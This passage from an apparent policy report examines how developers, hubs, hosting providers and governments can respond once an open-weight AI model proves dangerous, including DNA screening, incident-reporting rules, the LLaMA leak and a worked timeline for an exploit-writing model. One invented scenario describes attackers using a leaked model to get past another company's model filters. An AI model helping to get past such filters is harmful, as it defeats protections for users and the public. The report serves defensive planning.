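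Better design tools could also make the fix obsolete. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated software on short fragments of 5,505 of the redesigned sequences. Two of the four tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, or letters of DNA. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers warn that all four would fail against working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what a protein does could help, but none is ready for everyday use.

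### Which measure suits which danger

| Measure | Main cost | Against changed copies | Does it need the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the model's output | Retraining, and reviewing false alarms | Weakens with fine-tuning or editing | No |
| Watermark in the weights | Running large models to check each text | Survives compression; fades with fine-tuning | Yes, before release |
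| Comparing weights to find a parent | Cheap for one pair, high for a whole hub | Works on many fine-tuned copies; merged and disguised ones are harder | No |
| Screening DNA orders | Software and staff at every company | Doesn't depend on which copy made the design; weakens as designs improve | No |

Screening DNA orders stays effective longest when people modify the model, because it doesn't depend on which model produced the design. Fixing the gap in screening didn't require anyone to withdraw the open-source design tools or persuade their developers to help. The team could also prepare the fix in secret, because few people knew about the gap and a small number of companies could close most of it.

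Defenders have no equally good place to intervene against hacking. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS points out in the Microsoft Research podcast that a biological threat has to become a physical object before it can do harm. An exploit works as soon as somebody runs it. Criminals still need servers, web addresses and a way to collect money, and a company that supplies one of these can refuse. Binance's pause on withdrawals in October was a late intervention of this kind. But there are many more of these suppliers than there are in the DNA industry, and some don't vet their customers.

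For fake sexual images, the last step is usually sharing them, so a detector on a large platform could limit the harm even if it missed images sent privately. Whoever runs the detector would have to keep testing it against new derivatives of the model. The DNA companies face the same task, and Diggans would like to repeat their test every six months, because the design tools in the study were already two years old at publication.

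## Have responses been planned or improvised?

Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann had a response team, confidential partners and updated software ready before they told the wider DNA industry about the gap in its screening. The nearest equivalent for GLM-5.3 was Z.ai's two-week delay. Researchers and governments have published several plans for AI models that turn out to be dangerous, but most omit open-weight models or include little about what to do once people have the files.

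### A detailed plan for closed models

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) borrows a four-stage plan from the way companies respond to computer break-ins. The developer first works out what could go wrong, what evidence would trigger action and who can order it. In the second stage it monitors how people use the model, and in the third it restricts the model if there is a problem. Finally, it repairs the model, restores service and reviews what happened.

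The plan lists 20 specific restrictions, from blocking one user or capping the number of prompts to cutting the power to the servers. With so many options, a developer can often avoid a full shutdown, which could break its customers' products. Still, O'Brien, Ee and Williams mention that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Meta withdrew only Galactica's public demo, however, and people could still download the weights.

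The plan excludes open-source models because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". However, in one of its invented scenarios, a powerful model's weights leak and attackers use the model to find ways past the filters of another company's closed model. The second company cannot do anything about the leaked copies, so it withdraws its own model, trains its defences against the leaked one and restores service.

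More of the plan could apply to open-weight models than this exclusion suggests. A hosting provider controls its customers' access, so it could use nearly all of the 20 restrictions. A developer can also decide in advance who will investigate a report about its published weights and whom to tell if the report is true.

### What later plans add

In April 2024, GitHub and the non-profit Partnership on AI held a workshop on who should do what about open models. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) describes 15 measures that came out of it. Ten are meant to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it.

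One of the three is for developers and hubs to write policies for retiring a model. These should set out when to stop hosting it and when to change its licence to limit or prohibit further use. Changing the licence would often achieve little. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable, so people who already have the model could ignore stricter terms. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that the original developer cannot shut down systems that other people have built with its weights.

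Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) suggests judging open models more strictly before release because so few remedies exist afterwards. Elizabeth Seger's report for the British think tank Demos, *Open horizons* (2024), also concentrates on the evidence a developer should collect before deciding to release a model. According to *Open Horizons*, a summary by OpenMined, which took part in the project, one idea was to keep some of a model's capabilities outside the shared weights by having the model look up information in a separate store. If the developer kept that store on its own servers, it could withdraw the store later. However, an attacker might replace the store with other documents, and withdrawing it would not remove abilities already in the weights.

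The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered the question in a 2024 report. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* sets out the case for monitoring open models and building the capacity to respond, instead of restricting them immediately. NTIA recommended a programme to collect and evaluate evidence and act on it, possibly by restricting access to models.

CAISI now does much of the collecting and evaluating, but it is unclear what would lead to action. When it ranked GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model at hacking, no public rule determined what should happen next. Zhang notes that governments recognise restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it. Restrictions could also come too late. NTIA points out that the French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a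 file-sharing network, so no single website could have stopped the downloads.

The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 overview describes 11 strategies for open-weight models. Only one is mainly about withdrawing a model after release, and the overview gives it three sentences, which recommend stopping downloads and offering a safer replacement. The institute considers filtering the training data and giving auditors full access to the model among the most important strategies, and both are most useful before release.

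Bengio and colleagues (2026) go furthest in planning for copies that nobody can withdraw. They group society's defences by whether they resist an attack, keep services running during it, help them recover or make the next attack less harmful. Defences against hacking include dividing up networks so that an intruder cannot reach everything, and keeping backups offline. These work whichever model an attacker uses. But there is little evidence of how well such defences work against AI, and their report makes no recommendations about who should pay for them or take charge in an emergency.

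### What companies have promised

Twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Under a typical framework, Zhang writes, if tests show that a model has crossed a certain level of capability, the company takes steps it has already chosen, such as restricting the model to verified users or not releasing it. Neither step is possible once a model's weights are public.

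Meta's first framework, from February 2025, followed this pattern. Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical". OpenAI also tested an adversarially fine-tuned version of gpt-oss before releasing the model.

Some licences give developers more power in theory. In the licence for early versions of its open model Gemma, Google reserved the right to restrict use that broke the rules, "remotely or otherwise", though it had no obvious way of doing this on a user's own computer. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 said users should make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but many kept using 1.5 for years.

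Public commitments from Chinese developers vary. Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar to gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Moonshot should at least know its largest commercial hosts through Kimi K3's licence, so it could contact them about a danger. Z.ai has come closest to addressing what happens after release, in its guide with Concordia AI, but the guide is general and does not commit Z.ai to particular steps.

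None of these seven companies seems to have published a specific plan for handling a danger it discovers in weights it has already released. The lack of common rules makes this less surprising. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that there is no widely adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

Planning was also weak for closed models, at least in 2024. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contained no clear, actionable plan for incidents after release. Anthropic had promised to develop procedures for such incidents, including severe jailbreaks, but gave no details. These companies could at least improvise a response, because they still controlled their models.

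### What developers must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, also covers risk management after a model is on the market. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Developers are also supposed to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they no longer consider its risks acceptable.

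Bengio and colleagues list Google, OpenAI and six other companies that signed the code. Meta refused to sign, and none of the four Chinese developers is on the list. Even a signatory's open model may be exempt, because the relevant chapter covers only models with systemic risk. OpenAI's model card reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. At the processors' top speed for ordinary 16-bit calculations, that is about 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model is probably below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

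Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents. The law defines deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model, so in principle it covers open weights.

The law would rarely apply to an ordinary cyberattack with an open model, however. Like the July version of the FRONTIER Act, it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. One type of reportable incident involves unauthorised access to weights, which cannot happen in the usual sense if the developer has published them. Another involves a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack would generally count as a catastrophe only if the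 model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack closely directed by a criminal might not qualify.

Both systems also depend on the developer learning of the incident, which may never happen if the attacker ran the model privately. A laboratory finding that a model can build exploits may not count as an incident on its own, because nobody has yet been harmed.

| Plan or rule | Main provision after release | Can it affect existing copies? |
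|---|---|---|
| O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) | Four-stage response with 20 restrictions | No; excludes open models |
| Srikumar and colleagues (2024) | Policies for ending hosting or changing the licence | Only if users comply |
| *Open horizons* (2024) | Little; focuses on the release decision | No |
| NTIA (2024) | Monitor, evaluate and possibly restrict access | No, but could slow further spread |
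| UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Stop downloads and offer a safer replacement | Only if users switch |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026) | Removal by hubs, and stronger defences in society | No, but defences can reduce the harm |
| Company frameworks | Mostly tests and decisions before release | No |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) | Incident reports, and withdrawal or recall | Only if users comply |
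| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and a published response process | No |

### The LLaMA leak

Meta had to respond to an uncontrolled release in 2023, before most of these plans existed. It announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Another person then suggested adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. A week after the leak, a programmer published free software that could run a smaller version of LLaMA on a laptop.

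Meta continued to give researchers access and defended its approach as a balance between openness and responsibility. Later in March it sent takedown requests to sites including GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub removed a program for downloading the weights, but people could still get them through file-sharing networks. Meta's requests relied on copyright law, and it was uncertain whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers calculated by a computer.

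On 6 June, 95 days after the leak, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They warned that people could misuse LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment, and criticised Meta for releasing it with too few protections. They also asked how the company had assessed the risks and what it had done since the leak. The letter put public pressure on Meta but came far too late to limit the spread of the weights.

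Six weeks later Meta openly released the next version, Llama 2. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) dates the launch to 18 July 2023 and treats it as the start of a three-year period that culminated in Kimi K3. The leak may have encouraged Meta by showing how many developers wanted the earlier model, though the company also had commercial reasons to build a following. Llama 2 had more safety training than its predecessor. Its licence let Meta require users to delete the model if they broke the terms, but not simply because Meta had found it dangerous.

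Meta controlled its own response and had rules for who could receive the weights, but it does not seem to have had a public plan for a leak. It responded with a legal tool designed for other purposes, and its next release made most of the original restrictions pointless.

### Who was in charge in other cases?

Hugging Face also seems to have improvised with GPT-4chan, since it first disabled one feature and then blocked downloads. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was unclear who could withdraw the model. When Runway published it in October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down but soon dropped the request. Runway deleted the model almost two years later.

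The cases below differ in how much people had settled beforehand.

| Case | Who led | What was already in place | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta | Access rules for researchers | Takedown requests within the month; senators' letter after 95 days |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2023–24 | No one overall | A licence clause about using the latest version | Eight months from the report on its training data to deletion |
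| Civitai's ban, 2025 | Civitai, under pressure from payment processors | Rules against some uses, but not against models of real people | Thousands of deleted models back online within about two months |
| Malware on Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | A ban on malware and a way to disable files | At most three days after Düzgün's scan |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | No one overall | Two weeks of early access for security partners | First US government assessment after 20 days |

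Hugging Face dealt with the malware fastest. Almost everyone agreed that it should be removed, a researcher had identified the exact files, and one company could disable them. This made the decision much easier than with GLM-5.3, so the difference in speed does not prove that a written plan would have helped, but it suggests that responses are faster when people have already agreed what is unacceptable and who can act.

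The developer, testers, hubs and software makers each handled part of the response to GLM-5.3, but nobody coordinated them. Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should be accountable when people modify an open model for harmful purposes.

CAISI's assessment came after 20 days, which was fast compared with the eight months for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b would be downloaded about two million times in 20 days. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 came out before the weights, but nobody had agreed on a way to use it to postpone the release.

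### Has improvisation been good enough?

There is a reasonable case that improvisation has worked. The LLaMA leak did not cause a known disaster, and researchers used the model widely. Even after the alarms of October 2026, Nathan Lambert thought the system was working. Hugging Face also improvised successfully when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. A rigid plan to withdraw capable open models could have removed that option.

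*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly treats the July break-in as evidence against relying on closed access for safety, because the attackers were closed models. A plan limited to open models would indeed miss some emergencies, but the break-in does not show that open models need no plan of their own.

NTIA's argument for monitoring supports waiting, at least for a while. Officials can use the time to hire experts, learn which risks are real and target their response more precisely, while the public keeps the benefits of open models. But NTIA was proposing that the government build its capacity to respond before an emergency occurs. NTIA also warns that this would require significant investment across government, and that a badly run programme could spend the money without reducing the risks much.

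Critics of improvisation argue that earlier emergencies were easy to handle. Tech Policy Press wrote in December 2024 that incidents had been relatively harmless because even the most capable models did not seem able to make catastrophes much more likely or severe. GLM-5.3 can build browser exploits, so a calm response to LLaMA is weak evidence of how well people would cope with a model like GLM-5.3. The article also argued that companies cannot wait for a serious incident before they start planning, because good incident plans take time to put in place.

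People who value open models have their own reason to plan. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that the dangers may become clear only after a major misuse, which could quickly turn the public against openness. Governments might then impose broader restrictions than they would have chosen in calmer conditions.

The critics' case is stronger as an argument for planning before the next model than as a judgement on the past, because nobody can show that a plan would have prevented particular attacks in autumn 2026. Having a plan also doesn't guarantee that people can use it. Before WannaCry, the UK's Department of Health had a written plan for cyberattacks, with roles for national and local organisations, but had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that when the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response.

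## What would a prepared response contain, and in what order?

A plan for open-weight models can borrow from fields that have working procedures. Software companies coordinate repairs with hundreds of others, food and drug companies recall products, and US government agencies have written instructions for dealing with computer break-ins. These procedures depend on things that may be missing when a model proves dangerous, such as a fix or a record of who has the product.

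### Who hears first

When a flaw affects many companies' products, somebody has to decide whom to tell first. The CERT Coordination Center's guidance, *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, puts the company that can write the patch among the first to be told, because everyone else has to wait for it. While the patch is being prepared, the participants usually agree to an embargo, which means keeping the details secret until a set date.

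An embargo is more likely to leak as more parties join. If each party has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, ten parties will keep the secret 99% of the time, but 1,000 parties will keep it only 37% of the time. CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. If each vendor had the same 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking, the chance of no leak would have been 19%.

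CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* advises participants to end an embargo immediately if the details leak or attackers are already using the flaw, and to publish whatever advice they have. In a working draft, NTIA (2015) considered an unnoticed leak worse than a public one because defenders still believe they have time. That risk is greater when anyone can download a model that finds the flaw.

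Guidance differs on how to treat people who leak. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from an international association of security teams, suggests that groups could expel them. CERT/CC recommends against punishing them. Expelling a major hub would leave an AI response group without a company it needs, so CERT/CC's approach seems more practical here.

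### Matching the notice to the danger

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to health, as defined in federal regulations (eCFR). The last column lists suggested equivalents for a model.

| Class | Danger from the product | Public warning | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Usually | Working attacks on equipment that keeps people safe |
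| II | Temporary harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | In some urgent cases | Help that only an expert could use |
| III | Harm unlikely | Not normally | Little more than older tools offer |

The FDA's *Public Warning and Notification of Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7* (2019) says a company should generally issue a warning within 24 hours after the agency tells it that one is appropriate. If the company refuses, the FDA can publish its own. A warning should identify the product, explain the danger and tell people what to do, without promoting the company or its other products. By that standard, the Commerce Secretary should not have used CAISI's DeepSeek report to celebrate American AI.

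The FDA accepts that private notices may be enough if a company knows exactly where its products went. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't know this, so a serious danger will nearly always require a public notice. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, recall plans also specify how many recipients will be contacted to check that they acted, from all of them to none. A developer could check with every major hub and hosting provider, but not with people who hold private copies.

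### Roles and practice

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI, wrote the US government's instructions for responding to computer break-ins. Its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) tells agencies to decide how they will appoint an incident manager, to set up a way to communicate outside the affected network, and to train staff with exercises.

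In 2026 CISA learned that a contractor had left the agency's passwords and keys in a public repository for almost six months. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the researcher who reported the leak said CISA had ignored nine automated alerts, and the agency then took more than 48 hours to invalidate many of the keys. The researcher had also struggled to find the right place to report the leak. CISA admitted in its review that it had no playbook for this kind of leak and had to write one during the emergency. CISA writes incident playbooks and still missed this scenario, so an AI developer should not expect a general incident plan to cover published weights.

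Exercises can expose such gaps. Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach* describes another case, in which a federal agency's outdated, untested plan delayed outside help. An AI developer could start by sending a test message to its contact at each hub and timing the replies.

### What to settle before release

| Preparation | What the developer should settle | What happens if it waits |
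|---|---|---|
| Named contact | Two people with authority to act, and a public address for reports | Whoever finds the danger loses days looking for somebody to tell |
| Hubs and hosting providers | A contact at each, and the evidence each needs | Strangers have to build trust during an emergency |
| Thresholds | Which findings trigger which actions, and who decides | The developer sets the standard when it has most to lose |
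| Fingerprints | Hashes of all official files, and any identifier built into the weights | Hashes are still possible, but nobody can add an identifier to existing copies |
| Head start | Early access for makers of products the model can attack | Attackers get the model at the same time |

Only a built-in identifier and the head start cannot be added later. The other preparations can be, but they take longer to arrange once a response is urgent. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise, found that established relationships are key to effective coordination.

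The thresholds should cover the period before anyone fully understands the problem. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and recommends preparing a short-term containment plan before deployment. Containing an open-weight model depends on hubs and hosting providers, so the plan should specify what they will do while testing continues.

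Fingerprints (file hashes) help make requests precise. Zentera points out that a hash identifies one file, whereas a model's name identifies a family. A hub asked only to remove "the model" has to guess which versions the request covers.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer published a model a month ago and people have downloaded it 30,000 times. A tester finds that it can write a working attack on a common industrial controller, a small computer that opens valves and starts pumps in factories and waterworks. The controller's maker doesn't know about the flaw the attack uses and will need three weeks to produce a patch.

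| Time after discovery | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–6 | Tester | Saves the prompts, outputs and file hashes, and repeats the attack on a disconnected controller |
| Hour 6 | Tester | Phones the controller's maker and a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and sends the model's developer a shorter account |
| Hours 6–24 | Second laboratory | Repeats the test and tries older models on the same task |
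| Hour 24 | Coordinator | Appoints a case lead and agrees a three-week embargo |
| Hour 36 | Hosting providers | Screen requests for this kind of attack and check any records for earlier ones |
| Hour 48 | Hubs | Identify copies and derivatives, but leave the pages up |
| Hour 72 | Controller's maker | Confirms a temporary protection, such as blocking remote programming |
| Week 1 | Government cyber agencies | Publicly advise operators to take industrial controllers off the internet, without naming the controller or the model |
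| Week 3 | Maker, agencies, hubs and hosting providers | Release the patch, publish the full advisory and restrict the model on the same day |
| Weeks 4–8 | Maker and agencies | Check whether operators have installed the patch |
| Week 12 | All participants | Review the response and publish what they learned |

The tester phones the controller's maker before the second laboratory has finished because a false alarm would take up only a day or so of the maker's time. The public steps come after independent confirmation. If an older open model can write the same attack, asking the hubs to restrict this one will achieve little, but the patch is just as urgent.

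The developer needs to know the affected files and the type of target, but it doesn't need the full exploit because it can't repair the controller. The tester should run the model on private computers. CISA similarly warns investigators not to submit malware to public analysis services, where attackers might notice it.

About ten organisations know the details in the first three days. CERT/CC says infrastructure operators can sometimes be told early if they can protect themselves before a patch exists, but admits that choosing fairly among them is hard. Telling 1,000 waterworks the details would probably cause a leak, while a general public notice would reach all of them and reveal less.

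FIRST describes a middle course, in which a company names the affected product and the worst possible impact but gives no technical hints. In April 2016, for example, the OpenSSL project gave users five days' notice of serious security fixes. Such advance notice is riskier when attackers have a model that can search for flaws. In the Firefox tests by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks within 48 hours. Finding a flaw without seeing the fix is harder, but naming the controller five days early would tell attackers which product to search. The first notice in the example therefore covers industrial controllers in general.

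### Remove the model first, or wait for the patch?

Leaving the model online for three weeks is the most debatable part of this schedule. Copies downloaded in that time can't be recalled, and a hub that knowingly left the files up would find it hard to defend itself after an attack. But deleting a popular model without explanation would prompt people to ask what was wrong with it, and some who already had a copy might find the flaw before the patch was ready.

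CISA describes a similar dilemma in computer break-ins, where acting too early can alert an intruder before defenders have found everything the intruder controls. Waiting can make the removal of an intruder more complete, but not the removal of an open-weight model, so the delay is worthwhile only to allow time for the patch.

A break-even calculation, like the one for public warnings, shows how the answer depends on timing. Suppose people download the model 1,000 times a day, removal stops half of new downloads, and the patch arrives three weeks later. The table counts "copy-days" before the patch, where one copy-day is one copy in somebody's hands for one day. The last column shows how much removal could increase attacks per copy-day before it did more harm than good.

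| When the tester finds the danger (invented figures) | Copy-days if hubs wait | Copy-days if hubs remove it at once | Increase that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day after release | 242,000 | 131,000 | 84% |
| 1 month after release | 851,000 | 740,000 | 15% |
| 6 months after release | 4.00 million | 3.89 million | 3% |

Immediate removal makes most sense in the first days after release, when few people have the model. After a month, the publicity could easily increase attacks by more than 15%, so waiting seems better in this example. The table treats all copies alike, but the people removal stops are probably less dangerous than average, which is another reason to wait. If attackers are already using the flaw, there is little left to hide, and the participants should publish the advice and restrict the model immediately.

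Hosting providers can act on the second day. They don't face the same choice because they can screen requests without removing anything from public view. Customers may notice new refusals, but these attract less attention than a missing model.

### If no fix exists

Suppose the controller's maker has gone out of business and nobody can write a patch. FIRST lists this among the reasons a flaw may never be fixed, and suggests responses such as explaining the situation publicly and listing alternative products. In this case, the coordinator or a government agency would have to do both.

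Secrecy is now useful only for as long as it takes to test a temporary protection. The full advisory, including the controller's name, should therefore move from week 3 to about day 4. It would tell operators to disconnect the controller, put a device in front of it that blocks programming commands, or run the equipment by hand until they can replace the controller. Agencies should try to contact every waterworks, since a public notice may not reach the people who run old machines.

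The hubs should restrict the model on the same day. The limit for a month-old model rises from 15% over three weeks to 86% over two years. The higher figure overstates the benefit of removal, because it assumes that downloads would have continued at the same rate and that no other open model would gain the same capability. But preventing a download does more good when the target will stay vulnerable for years. The case also has to stay open after the final review, so that somebody can keep track of the controllers until their owners have replaced them.

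### What could stop the plan from working

The tester may work for a competitor of the model's developer, as Anthropic's researchers did in their separate tests of GLM-5.3, so the second laboratory should have no stake in the result. Competition also affects what companies share and how fast they act. FIRST notes that software makers sometimes withhold information to gain an advantage, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that withdraws a model for safety may lose ground to less careful rivals. A hosting provider has the same worry if it is the only one to restrict a popular model.

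If providers acted together, they would solve that problem but could create a legal one. Competition law generally limits agreements between rivals about what they will sell, and a joint decision to drop another company's model might look like a boycott. It would probably be safer for an independent coordinator to send every provider the same evidence and let each decide separately. The providers' lawyers should settle this before an emergency.

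A developer in another country may be unable or unwilling to cooperate. China's rules on software flaws, for example, would stop a Chinese developer from freely sharing the details with a foreign coordinator. Most steps in the schedule don't need the developer, so the others could carry on without it if it doesn't answer within 24 hours. CERT/CC waits at least two weeks, and sometimes six, before considering a software maker unresponsive, which is too slow here.

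Finally, no single body has authority over all of the tester, the controller's maker, the developer, the hubs and the hosting providers. The FDA can require recalls of some products, including medical devices and foods, but CISA's AI playbook (2025) relies on voluntary information-sharing. *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from NIST and CAISI (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), lists the creation of an uncensored model as an example of misuse, but in May the two bodies were still planning recommendations for responding to misuse.

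Until a government fills this gap, companies can agree on procedures among themselves. CERT/CC's *Working with Others* recommends offering newcomers an embargo that others have already accepted, and suggests appointing a case lead if the participants cannot agree. A case lead could set the date for the advisory but could not make a hub remove anything. The agreement should therefore state what the other companies will do if one refuses to act or goes public early.
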